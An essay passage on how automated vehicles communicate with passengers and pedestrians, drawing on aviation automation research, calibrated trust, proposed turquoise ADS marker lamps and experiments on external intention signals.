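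Pilots also lose track of what the automation is set to do. A *mode error* occurs when someone acts as if a machine were in one mode while it is in another. In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after its pilots unknowingly selected a descent mode. They discovered the error about ten seconds before impact.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, list questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" that pilots asked when describing incidents the paper calls *automation surprises*. These surprises are most likely when an automated system acts without an immediately preceding instruction and gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, and its users don't fully understand how it works. Crews generally noticed the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, for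 instance when it flew past the point where it should have started to descend. By then there was sometimes too little time to recover.

A crew that asks what the aircraft will do next is trying to regain *situation awareness*, which the engineer Mica Endsley describes as a state of knowledge about a changing environment. Her 1995 theory has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen in the near future. A pedestrian reaches the first level when she sees a car slowing, the second when she recognises that it is braking for her, and the third when she predicts that it will stop before the line.

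Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted Endsley's theory for the US Army Research Laboratory to specify what an autonomous system should show its operator. The first of their three levels covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. The second covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. The third covers the outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood and uncertainty. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed actions and predicted outcomes.

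Chen's levels resemble Endsley's, but they describe what an interface shows rather than what a person knows. An intention cue that a car will stay stopped belongs to Chen's first level, but it gives the pedestrian a projection, which is Endsley's third level. If she believes the cue, she does not have to work out from the car's speed what it will do.

### Calibrated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) examines whether people trust a machine and whether they should. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship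 drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. People usually rely on what they trust, but not always. A pedestrian who distrusts a robotaxi may still step out in front of it because she is late for a train.

Trust that is well calibrated on average can still leave people in danger. Suppose a robotaxi yields in 95 of every 100 encounters at a crossing, and a pedestrian expects a 95% chance of it yielding each time. This does not help her predict the five times it will not yield. Lee and See describe two properties of trust that would help. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. *Specificity* is how closely it tracks a particular function of the system or a particular moment. A pedestrian's trust needs to change with the car in front of her and the moment she has to decide.

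In the Bayesian model of the braking car, general trust acts as the prior belief. Suppose the car is not going to stop and holds its speed all the way to the line. A pedestrian who began with a 50% chance that it would yield puts the chance at 22% after two seconds. One who began at 90% still puts it at 72%, with the car two seconds from the line. After another second her estimate drops to 17%, but she may already have stepped into the road. Overtrust delays what she learns from the car's movement until it is of little use.

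Lee and See also sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably, *process* is how it works, and *purpose* is what its designers built it for. Someone who only sees the cars in traffic learns mainly about performance. She could learn about process from a published driving policy, but she couldn't read it in the seconds before she crosses.

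Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to increase with transparency, since an operator who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. They judge an interface by whether operators accept the system's suggestions when they are right and override them when they are wrong. This is a better standard than the trust ratings that many studies collect, but it applies only to people who can override the system.

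### What carries over to a passenger

Norman argues that operators need feedback because equipment fails and they have to cope when it does. If equipment never failed, neither operators nor feedback would be needed. Failures also occur in a robotaxi's driving, but the passenger does not handle them, so Norman's reason does not apply to her while the car is moving. It does apply when the driving stops and she has to decide whether to stay in her seat. In a later essay, Norman extended his argument to cars with a trained driver on call and warned that these drivers become complacent. That warning does not apply to passengers, who do not supervise the driving.

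Norman's advice on how to give feedback applies to passengers better than his reason for giving it. The first officer's remark about having to correct more and more resembles what a taxi driver might say on reaching a doubtful lane, and both remarks are useful before anyone knows the cause. But a pilot has to keep track of what the aircraft is doing, while a passenger may want to sleep. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a study of what blind and low-vision people would need from fully automated cars, participants wanted information on demand, partly to avoid overload. For a passenger, providing information on demand seems a more sensible default than continual feedback.

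Motion matters to passengers too, though predictability is probably more useful to them than legibility. A passenger already knows the main goal because she chose the destination, so it helps her more if the car drives as she expects. The participants in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* worried less about mechanical failure than about how the car would drive. Smooth, predictable driving and clear cues such as the clicking of the indicator reassured them. This conflicts with the pedestrian's interests, because the hard early braking that would make the car's intention obvious from the kerb is likely to feel abrupt and unnecessary from the back seat.

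Passengers can still make mode errors, but in a narrower form. For example, a passenger might open the door because she thinks the ride has ended when the car has only paused in traffic. To prevent this, the car has to show that the ride is still in progress and what the controls will do at that moment. It does not need to show which internal driving mode is active.

Chen's levels need a different ranking for passengers. The reasoning behind an action helps an operator judge whether to overrule it, which a passenger cannot do. A prediction that the car will wait two minutes is more useful to her, because she can decide whether to phone ahead. Yet Deng and He found that many robotaxi riders expected detailed explanations specific to the situation, and one wanted the car to announce even routine lane changes. One rider said an explanation "would give me a sense of control and make me feel better".

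That remark shows why results from operators do not apply directly to passengers. An operator who feels more in control after reading a display should also perform better, and an experimenter can check this by counting her correct interventions, but a passenger makes none. Feeling calmer is worth something to the passenger, but it is not evidence that the display keeps her safer. A better test would be whether she can find the stop button and stays inside when getting out is dangerous.

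For a passenger, control can mean having a say in the trip rather than overseeing the machine. Participants in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* described it as being included in higher-level decisions about the trip, not as driving by hand. They valued the route profile, the estimated duration and the names of important streets. A passenger can act on this kind of information if the car also lets her change the route or the drop-off point.

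Lee and See's theory of trust applies to passengers almost unchanged, because a passenger depends on the car to reach her destination and is vulnerable during the ride. The difference is that an operator can take over as soon as his trust drops, while a passenger mostly has to decide whether to rely on the car when she books the ride. She therefore needs to know in advance how reliable the service is on that kind of trip, and she can learn little about rare failures from a dozen uneventful rides.

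### What carries over to a bystander

Trust is a less natural fit for a pedestrian. Lee and See describe an agent that acts on a person's behalf, and say that trust is relevant only if she depends on it for something related to her goals. A robotaxi does not act for the pedestrian in front of it, but she depends on it to stop once she steps off the kerb, so calibration still applies to her decision to cross.

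A pedestrian's errors resemble the ones that Chen and colleagues list for operators. Crossing in front of a car that will not stop is like accepting a wrong suggestion, and it could kill her. Waiting for a car that has already yielded is like rejecting a right one, and it usually delays her by a few seconds. A signal that reduces total errors may therefore be harmful if it does so by making people cross more readily.

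Bystanders normally face all three conditions that Woods and Sarter associate with automation surprises: the car acts without their instruction, they have not been trained to understand it, and it may give them little or no feedback. They cannot learn the system through courses and hours of practice, as pilots do, so a signal that people have to learn is a much worse choice for a street than for a cockpit. Residents who encounter robotaxis every day will learn some of how they behave, but visitors and small children will not.

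Continual feedback makes little sense for someone who may pass fifty cars on a ten-minute walk. If every car reported its status, reasoning and predictions, the street would have the same surplus of signals that Norman criticises in control rooms. A pedestrian at the kerb needs a projection of what one car will do in the next few seconds, and the car's reasoning (Chen's second level) is of no use to her there.

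Norman's lesson about silence does apply to robotaxis. In one of his cases, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after the captain, who was incapacitated and possibly dead, stopped answering the first officer's callouts. The captain rarely answered even when he was well, so his silence alarmed nobody. A stationary robotaxi with no outside display looks the same whether it is waiting for a pedestrian or has failed. Adding a display gives people a signal whose absence they can interpret. Amann and colleagues cite an argument that an unlit external display may signal that the car will not yield. An operator that fits displays to only some of its cars, or doesn't notice when one fails, could therefore mislead people who have learned to look for them.

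We can learn little from most experiments on legible motion about how well it works for bystanders, because the participants sat still and paid attention. Some experiments involve supervisors. For example, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) studies people who watch a robot and correct it, and cites earlier findings that legible motion can lead them to give more informative feedback. It also cites studies in which legible motion improved perceived safety, comfort and trust. People can feel all of these without being safer, and trust that rises regardless of how well the machine works is miscalibrated.

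*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) provides a closer test. Participants walked back and forth along a hallway, putting coloured stickers on an easel at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way. They had their own task and no responsibility for the robot, so they were much more like pedestrians than pilots.

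In the first study, with 45 participants, the robot's movements showed either where it was heading or which side it would pass on. People walked more smoothly when it signalled the passing side, especially when it updated the signal as they moved. They also rated it as more competent and found the encounter less demanding. The same probably holds at a crossing, where a pedestrian cares whether the car will go before or after her, not where it is heading.

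Goyal and colleagues also account for distraction in the Bayesian formula by dividing every cost by a number, λ, that rises with inattention. When λ is very large, the observer considers every intention equally likely, whatever the motion. In the braking example, a pedestrian with a λ of 2 needs seven seconds instead of three and a half to become 90% sure that the early-braking car will yield, and by then the car has almost stopped.

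Their second study, also with 45 people, tested the effect of distraction. Legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this, which is a reason to measure what people do as well as what they say. The result is encouraging for cars that communicate through movement, because pedestrians are often on the phone or talking to someone. But a person who misjudges a slow indoor robot can step around it and try again, while a pedestrian in front of a car has less time and could be killed. The study therefore shows that people without a supervisory task can use legible motion, but not that they can safely rely on it around cars.

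## Status cues: showing that a machine is driving

A car's movement can show a pedestrian that it is about to stop, but not whether a person or a machine is driving. A status cue shows which of them is driving, while an intention cue shows what the car will do next. For example, a lamp showing that the automated driving system (ADS) is engaged stays lit whether the car stops at a crossing or drives straight over it, so a pedestrian cannot use the lamp to tell whether the car will stop.

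"A machine is driving" needs a more exact definition, because in a Level 2 car the software steers and brakes while a human supervises. Rule-makers in the United States have proposed that the lamp may be lit only when an automated driving system is driving and nobody in the car is expected to watch the road. Under this test, the lamp should be off in a Level 2 car even when the driver's hands are off the wheel. It seems the lamp should also be off in a robotaxi that a remote driver is steering, even though the front seat is empty.

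### The case for identification

The computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a general duty of identification in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015). The title refers to a British law that once required a person carrying a red flag to walk in front of a motor vehicle. Under his proposal, designers should not make an autonomous system act in ways that would lead people to think a human is involved, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. A driverless car might carry distinctive plates, as learner drivers do in many countries, and broadcast its position, speed and autonomy to the vehicles around it. Walsh concedes that such a law would need a precise definition of an autonomous system, and that mistaking a machine for something else may sometimes be beneficial.

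A cue that a machine is driving is similar to a learner's plate. Other drivers leave a learner more room because they know roughly how learners drive, even though the plate doesn't show what the learner will do next. A plate works less well for a car that changes mode during a trip. A Level 3 car may drive itself on the motorway and return to human control on the exit ramp, so it needs a signal that switches on and off.

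ADAC, the German motoring club, has a more practical reason for supporting a uniform lamp. Drivers wave each other through narrow gaps and expect an answer. Someone at the wheel of a Level 3 car may be reading, and a wave from her would not control the car anyway. With the lamp, other drivers would know not to expect a response. This benefit is modest, and it is largest when somebody is in the driver's seat, since drivers who can see an empty seat already know that nobody will wave back.

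Police also need to know whether a car is driving itself, because watching a film at the wheel may be legal in Level 3 mode and an offence otherwise, and an officer in the next lane cannot tell which mode the car is in. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), an archive's summary of a proposal to a UN task force on vehicle signals, lists traffic enforcement, social acceptance and the smooth passage of emergency vehicles among the reasons for requiring the lamps. Rescuers at a crash also have to know whether anyone was driving.

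These are good reasons for a lamp, but they do not show that pedestrians are owed one. A police officer can use the lamp to exercise authority over the driver, whereas a bystander benefits only indirectly, from better enforcement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when UN lighting experts discussed the lamps in October 2025, the chair and the experts from France, Japan and Europe's parts suppliers wanted them to be visible from every direction, for pedestrians as well as police. Making the lamp visible to pedestrians would not by itself give them a use for it.

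One possible reply is that people should not be deceived about what they are dealing with, whether or not the truth helps them. Rules that require chatbots to disclose that they are machines are based on the same idea. This argument has some force for a Level 3 car, because the person in the driver's seat appears to be driving. It has much less for a robotaxi, because the empty driver's seat and the sensors on the roof already make it fairly clear that a machine is driving.

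### Exploiting and harassing cautious cars

People who know that a car is automated may take advantage of it. Adam Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, treats a crossing as a game of chicken. Most pedestrians don't step out in front of human drivers, because the driver might be drunk, distracted or aggressive. A car programmed to avoid collisions removes much of that risk, so pedestrians can step out whenever they like and the car has to wait. The argument depends on pedestrians knowing which cars are automated, and a status cue would show them.

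The immediate effect is longer rides for passengers. Pedestrians could be injured if they assume that a car designed to stop for them will always be able to. Under hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h still needs about 14 m to stop after the brakes take hold. If a status lamp leads someone to step out 10 m ahead of that car, it has made her less safe, because even careful software can't stop the car in time.

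Drivers may adapt too. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes an experiment with an automated Chevrolet Bolt from Texas A&M University, in which people following the car felt more comfortable and left shorter gaps than they did behind human drivers. It also cites a finding that aggressive drivers were more likely to exploit automated vehicles.

Shorter gaps are not necessarily more dangerous. Other research cited in the same paper found that drivers behind automated vehicles kept shorter *time headways* (the gap divided by the follower's speed) but had longer *times to collision* (the gap divided by the difference between the two cars' speeds). For example, at about 20 m/s, a driver 30 m behind and closing at 3 m/s has a headway of 1.5 seconds and a time to collision of 10 seconds. A second driver, 20 m behind and closing at 1 m/s, has a headway of only one second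 but a time to collision of 20 seconds. The second driver is following more smoothly, but has less time to react if the car in front brakes hard for a pedestrian.

Harassment is a more serious worry. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty Waymo and set it on fire. Later that year two men in the city stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited for them to move. A human driver might have edged forward or reversed away, but the passenger could do neither, and the men could be fairly confident the car would not drive at them.

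The car industry has raised this concern about the lamps. GlobalAutoRegs' *Position paper on ADS marker lamps*, which summarises an industry submission to the UN's lighting experts, lists the risks of targeting and public violence, cargo robbery, harm to children, cyber-attack, and spoofing and misuse. It adds that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit in real traffic. A lamp on a lorry could, for example, show thieves that the cab is empty and that the lorry will probably stop if they stand in front of it. A lamp on a car could suggest to a stranger that the child in the back is travelling without an adult.

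However, people did not need a marker lamp to recognise either of the San Francisco cars. Waymo's cars carry bulky sensors and the company's name, so a lamp would add little to the danger their passengers already face. It would add more danger for vehicles that otherwise look ordinary, such as a driverless lorry or a privately owned car. A lamp is also most informative on those vehicles, so an operator cannot easily get the benefit without the risk. The industry's list does not include the likelihood of each harm, and a few notorious incidents are not enough to estimate it.

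### Tests of labelled vehicles

A status cue can only inform people who haven't already noticed that a car is driverless. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), 37 cyclists rode a set route and repeatedly met a car that sometimes appeared to have no driver. Only about 30% mentioned the missing driver in interviews after the first session. In the second session, the cyclists were told to look for a driver and correctly judged whether there was one 93% of the time. So people can usually tell whether a car has a driver if they look, but most don't look unless prompted.

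Some of the cyclists who noticed that the driver was missing felt curious, confused or more cautious, but most said it had not significantly affected how they interacted with the car. They paid more attention to what the car did and to their own safety. The study used one car in a controlled setting, and several cyclists said the setting had influenced them, so behaviour in heavy traffic could differ.

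Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, tested explicit labels. On a closed road, 24 people encountered a car with a fake driver in the driver's seat, while the real driver steered with a joystick from the passenger's side. In some trials the car had "self-driving" signs on its roof or on its bonnet and door, and the fake driver paid no attention to the road. In others the car looked conventional. The researchers measured each person's *critical gap*, the smallest gap in which they would start to cross, and asked how stressed they felt.

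Neither measure differed significantly between the labelled and unlabelled cars, although most participants said afterwards that the car's appearance had influenced them. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Its findings are also limited because only about half of the participants believed that the car was ever driving itself.

*Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) used a larger group, of 61 participants, and recorded where they looked. They watched videos of a car approaching a crossing without traffic lights and decided when they would cross. The car either yielded or did not, and it appeared in five forms: with a human driver, with nobody at the wheel, with a text label identifying it as automated, with sensors on the roof, and with a display that changed with its movement.

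The text label and the roof sensors had no significant effect on when people decided to cross, which depended mainly on how the car moved. Both did attract more and longer glances, especially when the car was yielding. A label that draws attention without improving the decision is slightly harmful to a pedestrian, who could have used that time to check the next lane. But the participants were watching a video, so they risked nothing by looking at the label for too long, and people might stop looking once labels became familiar.

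These results fit the objection that a status cue gives no information about what the car will do next. In the Bayesian model of the braking car, a lamp could change only the pedestrian's prior belief, which depends on her opinion of automated cars in general. Suppose she gives an unlabelled car a 50% chance of yielding. The lamp might raise this to 80% if she thinks machines are polite, or lower it to 20% if she thinks they are unreliable.

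| Belief that the car will yield, before it brakes | After two seconds of early braking | Time until she is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (lamp, trusts machines) | 93% | 1.3 seconds |
| 50% (no lamp) | 78% | 3.5 seconds |
| 20% (lamp, distrusts machines) | 47% | 5.7 seconds |

If a lamp made half the pedestrians in an experiment cross two seconds earlier and the other half two seconds later, the average would not change, and the researchers would report no effect. The dispute over the Texas experiment suggests that something similar happens among drivers. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* reports that a later study questioned the finding that people generally follow automated cars more closely, and argued that drivers respond to their own trust in the technology rather than to how the car drives.

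If so, a lamp could make some people safer and others less safe, even if it doesn't change the average response. It would help most where people have accurate beliefs about automated cars, which they might get from experience or from a published driving policy. Until people have such beliefs, researchers who test labels should report how responses vary with trust as well as the average response.

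### Why the lamp is blue-green

A *marker lamp* shows only that the ADS is engaged. Most colours already mean something else on the road. White light marks the front of a car and red the rear, while amber is for indicators and hazard lights. Many countries reserve blue for emergency vehicles, and green means "go", which a status lamp must not appear to signal. People can tell blue-green, which some documents call turquoise or cyan, apart from both blue and green. *The NHTSA Wants Custom Lights To Identify Driverless Cars* (O'Neill, 2026) explains that the colour in the American proposal was chosen for the same reason.

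If a colour has no existing meaning, people have to learn what it signals. Someone who sees turquoise lights for the first time might take them for decoration, so it is important for every manufacturer to use the lights in the same way.

The main technical guideline is J3134, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), from SAE International, the engineering body that also defined the levels of driving automation. It covers how the lamps should perform, where manufacturers should install them, and when they should switch on and off. SAE first issued it in May 2019 and revised it in December 2025. It is a recommended practice, so manufacturers have to follow it only if a regulator adopts it.

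China had a draft standard for a similar lamp by October 2023. That month, German and industry experts showed the UN's lighting group a test car whose turquoise lamps followed the basic concepts of both J3134 and the Chinese draft, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps* (2023).

Mercedes-Benz did the most to bring the lamps onto public roads. MarkLines' *Mercedes-Benz approved for turquoise-colored automated driving markers in California, Nevada* reports that the company got permission to use them in both states and planned to fit them first to test cars in California. The tests ran between 2023 and 2025 on cars with Drive Pilot, the company's Level 3 system.

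*ADS Marker Lamps*, a paper on Mercedes-Benz's research, reports high interest and positive feedback from customers, and benefits for drivers and traffic authorities. The company also sent a specially equipped fleet onto public roads in the United States and Germany to study how other road users interacted with its Level 3 cars. The customer studies are weak evidence about bystanders, because customers who want to read at the wheel have a reason to like a lamp that shows police they are allowed to, and other road users don't share that reason.

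The UN task force has been drafting an international regulation. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises the version of 7 September 2026, which comes from a group of vehicle-lighting experts. This draft would set the lamps' colours, viewing angles and separate brightness levels for day and night. The lamps would have to switch on automatically when the ADS takes over the driving, and the driver could not operate them by hand. Manufacturers would have to meet the requirements only if they fitted the lamps. Under a tentative clause, nothing in the regulation would prevent a ban on using the lamps, so a lamp that is legal in one country might have to stay off in another.

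The other proposal of that date would forbid flashing and any change in brightness except dimming at night. It would also let a marker lamp share space with an indicator if the lamp goes out on the side where the indicator is working. Both rules help keep the sign that a machine is driving separate from signals of what the car will do next. Without them, manufacturers could make the lamp pulse when the car was about to move, pedestrians would have to learn a different code for each brand, and the turquoise light might make a turn signal hard to see.

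Several questions were still open in September, including how to define day and night and whether to allow lamps on the roof. The task force planned to finish its draft at a meeting on 22 September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026). Japan's expert had urged the lighting group to be ready by mid-year, when the UN expected to complete its broader regulation on automated driving.

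### The American proposal

On 23 October 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles sold in the United States, proposed its own rules for marker lamps. The rules are part of a wider revision of the federal lighting standard, which is currently written as if every car had controls for a human driver. The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 26 October as document 2026-21794.

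Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* describes a proposal under which a car could have four to eight cyan lamps, with one or two on each of its four sides. Each lamp would sit at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground, separate from the other lights. A single front or rear lamp would go on the car's centreline, and paired lamps would have to be at the same height and evenly spaced. All the lamps would shine steadily and switch on and off together, and manufacturers could not add more cyan lights along the body.

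The lamps would be optional. NHTSA has not quantified any safety benefit and considers the available information insufficient to require lamps on all automated vehicles, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026). That seems fair, because the experiments give little reason to expect that labels make pedestrians safer. The lack of evidence is also a reason to collect data from cars that adopt the lamps, for example by comparing how often people cut in front of cars with and without them.

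If the lamp is optional, people can infer very little from its absence. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a crossing, 300 of them are driving themselves, and half of those have lamps. All 150 lit cars are automated, but so are 150 of the 850 dark cars, or more than one in six. A driver who waves at a dark car and waits for an answer may still be waving at a machine. This problem is small while automated cars are rare and grows as they spread, so the case for making the lamp compulsory could become stronger even if the lamp works no better.

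NHTSA asked for comments by 25 November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting*. The agency can still change or drop the proposal before issuing a final rule.

### Turquoise lights on supervised cars in China

Optional lamps leave some automated cars unmarked. In China, manufacturers fitted similar lights to Level 2 cars, which have only driver assistance, so some cars that were not automated carried the mark. In July 2026 Chinese regulators barred newly certified models from having these lights, and a draft of 20 October 2026 would reserve the lamp for cars at Level 3 and above.

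The manufacturers' motive was understandable, because a turquoise light makes a car look advanced, and a company that leaves it off may seem to be behind its competitors. ADAC had this kind of problem in mind when it argued that a standard lamp would limit manufacturers' individual marketing. But a colour standard cannot limit such marketing if nobody checks which cars use the colour.

A little arithmetic shows how quickly the lamp loses its meaning. The chance that a lit car is really driving itself is:

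P(automated | lit) = A ÷ (A + B)

If 10 automated cars pass with their lamps on and no other cars show the same light, 100% of the cars showing it are automated. If 90 supervised cars with driver assistance show it too, the share falls to 10%. These numbers are invented, but driver-assistance cars vastly outnumber Level 3 cars, so even if only a small share of them use the light, they can outnumber the automated cars showing it.

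A pedestrian who trusts the light will then be wrong nine times out of ten. She may stop trying to make eye contact with a driver who is responsible for the car and could have responded. If she learns from such mistakes, she will start to ignore the light even on cars where it is accurate. The problem is worse for the police, because an officer who sees a turquoise light and a driver on the phone cannot tell a legal Level 3 trip from a dangerous Level 2 one. The light could even give the Level 2 driver an excuse. It may also mislead that driver, who could reasonably wonder why her car signals that it is driving itself if she still has to watch the road.

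Regulators can prevent much of this by checking, before they approve a new model, that software controls the lamp and that no supervised mode can turn it on. Only roadside checks would catch lights that owners buy and fit themselves. Rules for new models also don't affect the lights on cars that people already own. Those cars may stay on the road for a decade or more, so unless manufacturers switch the old lights off, Chinese pedestrians will keep seeing turquoise lights on supervised cars long after the lamp has a legal meaning.

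## Intention cues: showing pedestrians what the vehicle will do

A pedestrian who knows that a machine is driving still has to work out whether the car will stop for her. She can learn a good deal from its movement, and could learn more from an intention cue, such as a light that pulses while the car gives way. How much the light helps depends on how clear the movement already is, and on whether she notices and trusts the light.

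### How pedestrians decide now

Drivers seldom wave pedestrians across, so pedestrians lose little when a car has no driver to do it. Lee and colleagues (2021), whose findings de Winter and Dodou discuss, observed 701 encounters between road users at several sites. Honking, flashed headlights and hand gestures were rare at all of them. Pedestrians questioned after crossing tended to say they had relied on what the vehicle was doing.

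Pedestrians also seem to judge by a car's movement when they cannot see a driver. In a 2016 "ghost driver" experiment, Rothenbücher and colleagues hid the driver so that the car looked empty. *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022), a later study of outside lights, reports that the pedestrians in that experiment decided whether to cross purely from the car's movement, but also wanted a clear sign that the car had detected them and that they could cross safely. De Winter and Dodou cite a similar result from Moore and colleagues (2019), who found that pedestrians hardly changed how they walked even when the driver's seat was empty.

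Drivers' faces can still matter, because pedestrians can learn something from a driver who isn't signalling. Most people would wait, for example, if they saw the driver looking down at a phone. Uttley and colleagues (2020) watched encounters in a car park and found that pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of them. Onkhar and colleagues (2022) varied the timing of a driver's eye contact in an online experiment, in which people held down a key for as long as they thought it was safe to cross. Eye contact had a strong effect when the car was slowing down or waiting. It made no difference while the car was far away, and it did not persuade people to cross in front of a car that was pulling away.

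So gestures are rare, but glances at the driver are common, at least in car parks. They matter most when the car is slow or stationary, which is also when its movement is least informative. The driver of a car moving at walking pace may be giving way, looking for a parking space or about to speed up. The pedestrian facing the robotaxi that stopped short of the crossing has the same problem, with no driver to look at.

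*External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* (Brill, Payre and colleagues, 2023) defines a *shared space* as a street or square where planners have removed kerbs and centre lines and people work out among themselves who goes first, without formal rules. City centres and university campuses have such spaces, and operators often introduce low-speed automated shuttles there. Every vehicle in a shared space moves slowly, so a slow approach is poor evidence that a shuttle will yield. Brill and colleagues found little research on signals on the outside of vehicles in these places.

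People also misjudge movement on ordinary roads. De Winter and Dodou describe an analysis of 56 European crashes at intersections that involved pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the injured person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming the driver had seen them too. New kinds of movement can also be confusing. Sripada and colleagues (2021) showed 1,104 people animations of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to signal that it would stop. The shift had only a small effect, and many viewers thought the car was avoiding them or that something had gone wrong.

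### What a signal adds to braking

An automated driving system plans to brake before it brakes. A light can show pedestrians this plan at once, whereas the vehicle's movement reveals it only gradually. De Winter and Dodou call the possible gain "superhuman performance", because a human driver has no easy way to show that she is about to slow down.

In the Bayesian model of the braking car, a signal, such as a light, is one more piece of evidence. Suppose a pedestrian believes that cars that will yield show the light 95% of the time and other cars show it 5% of the time. Seeing the light then multiplies her odds that the car will yield by 95 ÷ 5, or 19. The table adds this light, on from the start, to the two cars from the earlier example. One brakes evenly from 40 m away, and the other holds its speed for three seconds before braking hard.

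| Seconds | Early braking, no light | Early braking, light | Late braking, no light | Late braking, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 65% | 97% | 40% | 93% |
| 2 | 78% | 99% | 22% | 84% |
| 3 | 87% | 99% | 2% | 31% |
| 4 | 92% | Over 99% | 22% | 84% |

A pedestrian who waits until she is 90% sure that a car will yield can set off immediately in front of the early-braking car if it has the light, which saves her three and a half seconds. The light on the late-braking car also convinces her at first, but she changes her mind as the car keeps coming at full speed, and by then she may be in the road. An operator therefore cannot use a light to make up for late braking. The light also saves less time if she trusts it less. If she thinks a yielding car is only three times as likely as any other to show the light, she has to watch the early-braking car for nearly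 two seconds before she is sure.

De Winter and Dodou illustrate the gain with a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues (2019). Its 28 participants stood at the side of a road and held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. Most of the cars drove past at 50 km/h. Some braked from 35 m away and stopped 7.5 m short of the participant. They had either no signal or one of four: a front brake light, a moving strip of light, a smile or the word "WALK". The signal came on when the car was 50 m, 35 m or 20 m away, which was about a second before braking began, as it began, or just over a second after.

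With no signal, people felt safe while the car was far away, stopped feeling safe as it approached, and felt safe again once it had clearly slowed. When the car was 20 m away, no more than five of the 28 participants were pressing the button to show they felt safe. If a signal had come on at 50 m or 35 m, between 11 and 20 were pressing it, depending on the design. Signals increased the share of the encounter during which people felt safe from 65% to between 74% and 76%. The encounter lasted 8.4 seconds, so people were willing to cross for roughly 0.7 to 0.9 seconds longer.

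The gain was largest when the signal came on before the car had started to brake. The car's movement doesn't yet show that it will stop, so the pedestrian must rely on the signal alone. Doing so saves her time but puts her at risk if the signal is wrong. In this experiment, the signals came on only when the car was going to stop, so trusting them was always right. Participants were also in no danger, because they pressed a button and stayed on the virtual pavement.

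### Pedestrians, drivers and cyclists in virtual reality

Most experiments use one pedestrian and one car, but *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp et al., 2026) tested the same signal on people in three roles. Wearing a headset, each of the 40 participants crossed a two-lane road on foot, drove a simulated car and rode a stationary bicycle. The automated car always yielded. In some trials, a band of cyan light pulsed slowly on all four sides of the car, and nobody explained it to the participants.

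Participants liked having the light in every role. On average, they rated how safe they felt at 1.62 with the light and 0.64 without it, on a scale from −3 to +3. Trust rose from 2.97 to 3.72 on a five-point scale, and they found the encounters less mentally demanding. Their behaviour was less consistent.

| Role | Situation | Time before entering the road or junction, with the light |
|---|---|---|
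| Driver | Junction where every car has to wait for another | 1.3 seconds shorter |
| Pedestrian | Two-lane road with a mixture of automated and ordinary cars | No significant difference |
| Cyclist | Riding straight on past cars that are turning right | 1.4 seconds longer |

The differences probably arose because the driver and the cyclist needed different information. The driver's junction had no signs or traffic lights, and under German priority rules each of the three cars had to wait for one of the others. None of them was moving, so the driver could not tell from their movement who would yield, and a light that meant "I am waiting for you" broke the deadlock. The cyclist already had right of way. In two of the three traffic conditions, cyclists looked at the automated cars more when the cars had the light, which may be why they took longer.

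The timing of the experiment may explain the pedestrian result. The automated car did not stop for pedestrians until at least 18 seconds had passed, but in the simpler versions of the scene they entered the road after 13 or 14 seconds on average. If crossing times were measured from the start of the scene, many of them must have crossed through a gap in the traffic before any car yielded, so a yielding signal could not have made them cross sooner. The experiment therefore does not show that the light is useless to pedestrians. But it does show that Colley and colleagues could not have learned from the ratings alone how the light affected behaviour, because cyclists also felt safer with it but were slower.

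A signal might distract people less if it came on only when they needed it. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, built a display that stays dark unless the pedestrian and the car seem to have conflicting plans. To judge what the pedestrian will do, the software calculates the steady acceleration she would need to reach the point where their paths cross at the same moment as the car:

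a = 2(d − vT) ÷ T²

T is the time the car will take to reach that point, d is the pedestrian's distance from it and v is her walking speed. Suppose the car is four seconds away and she is walking at 1.2 m/s. If she is 3 m from the point, a is about −0.2 m/s². She would have to slow down to arrive at the same time as the car, so she will probably go first. If she is 8 m from it, a is 0.4 m/s². She would have to speed up, so she will probably let the car pass.

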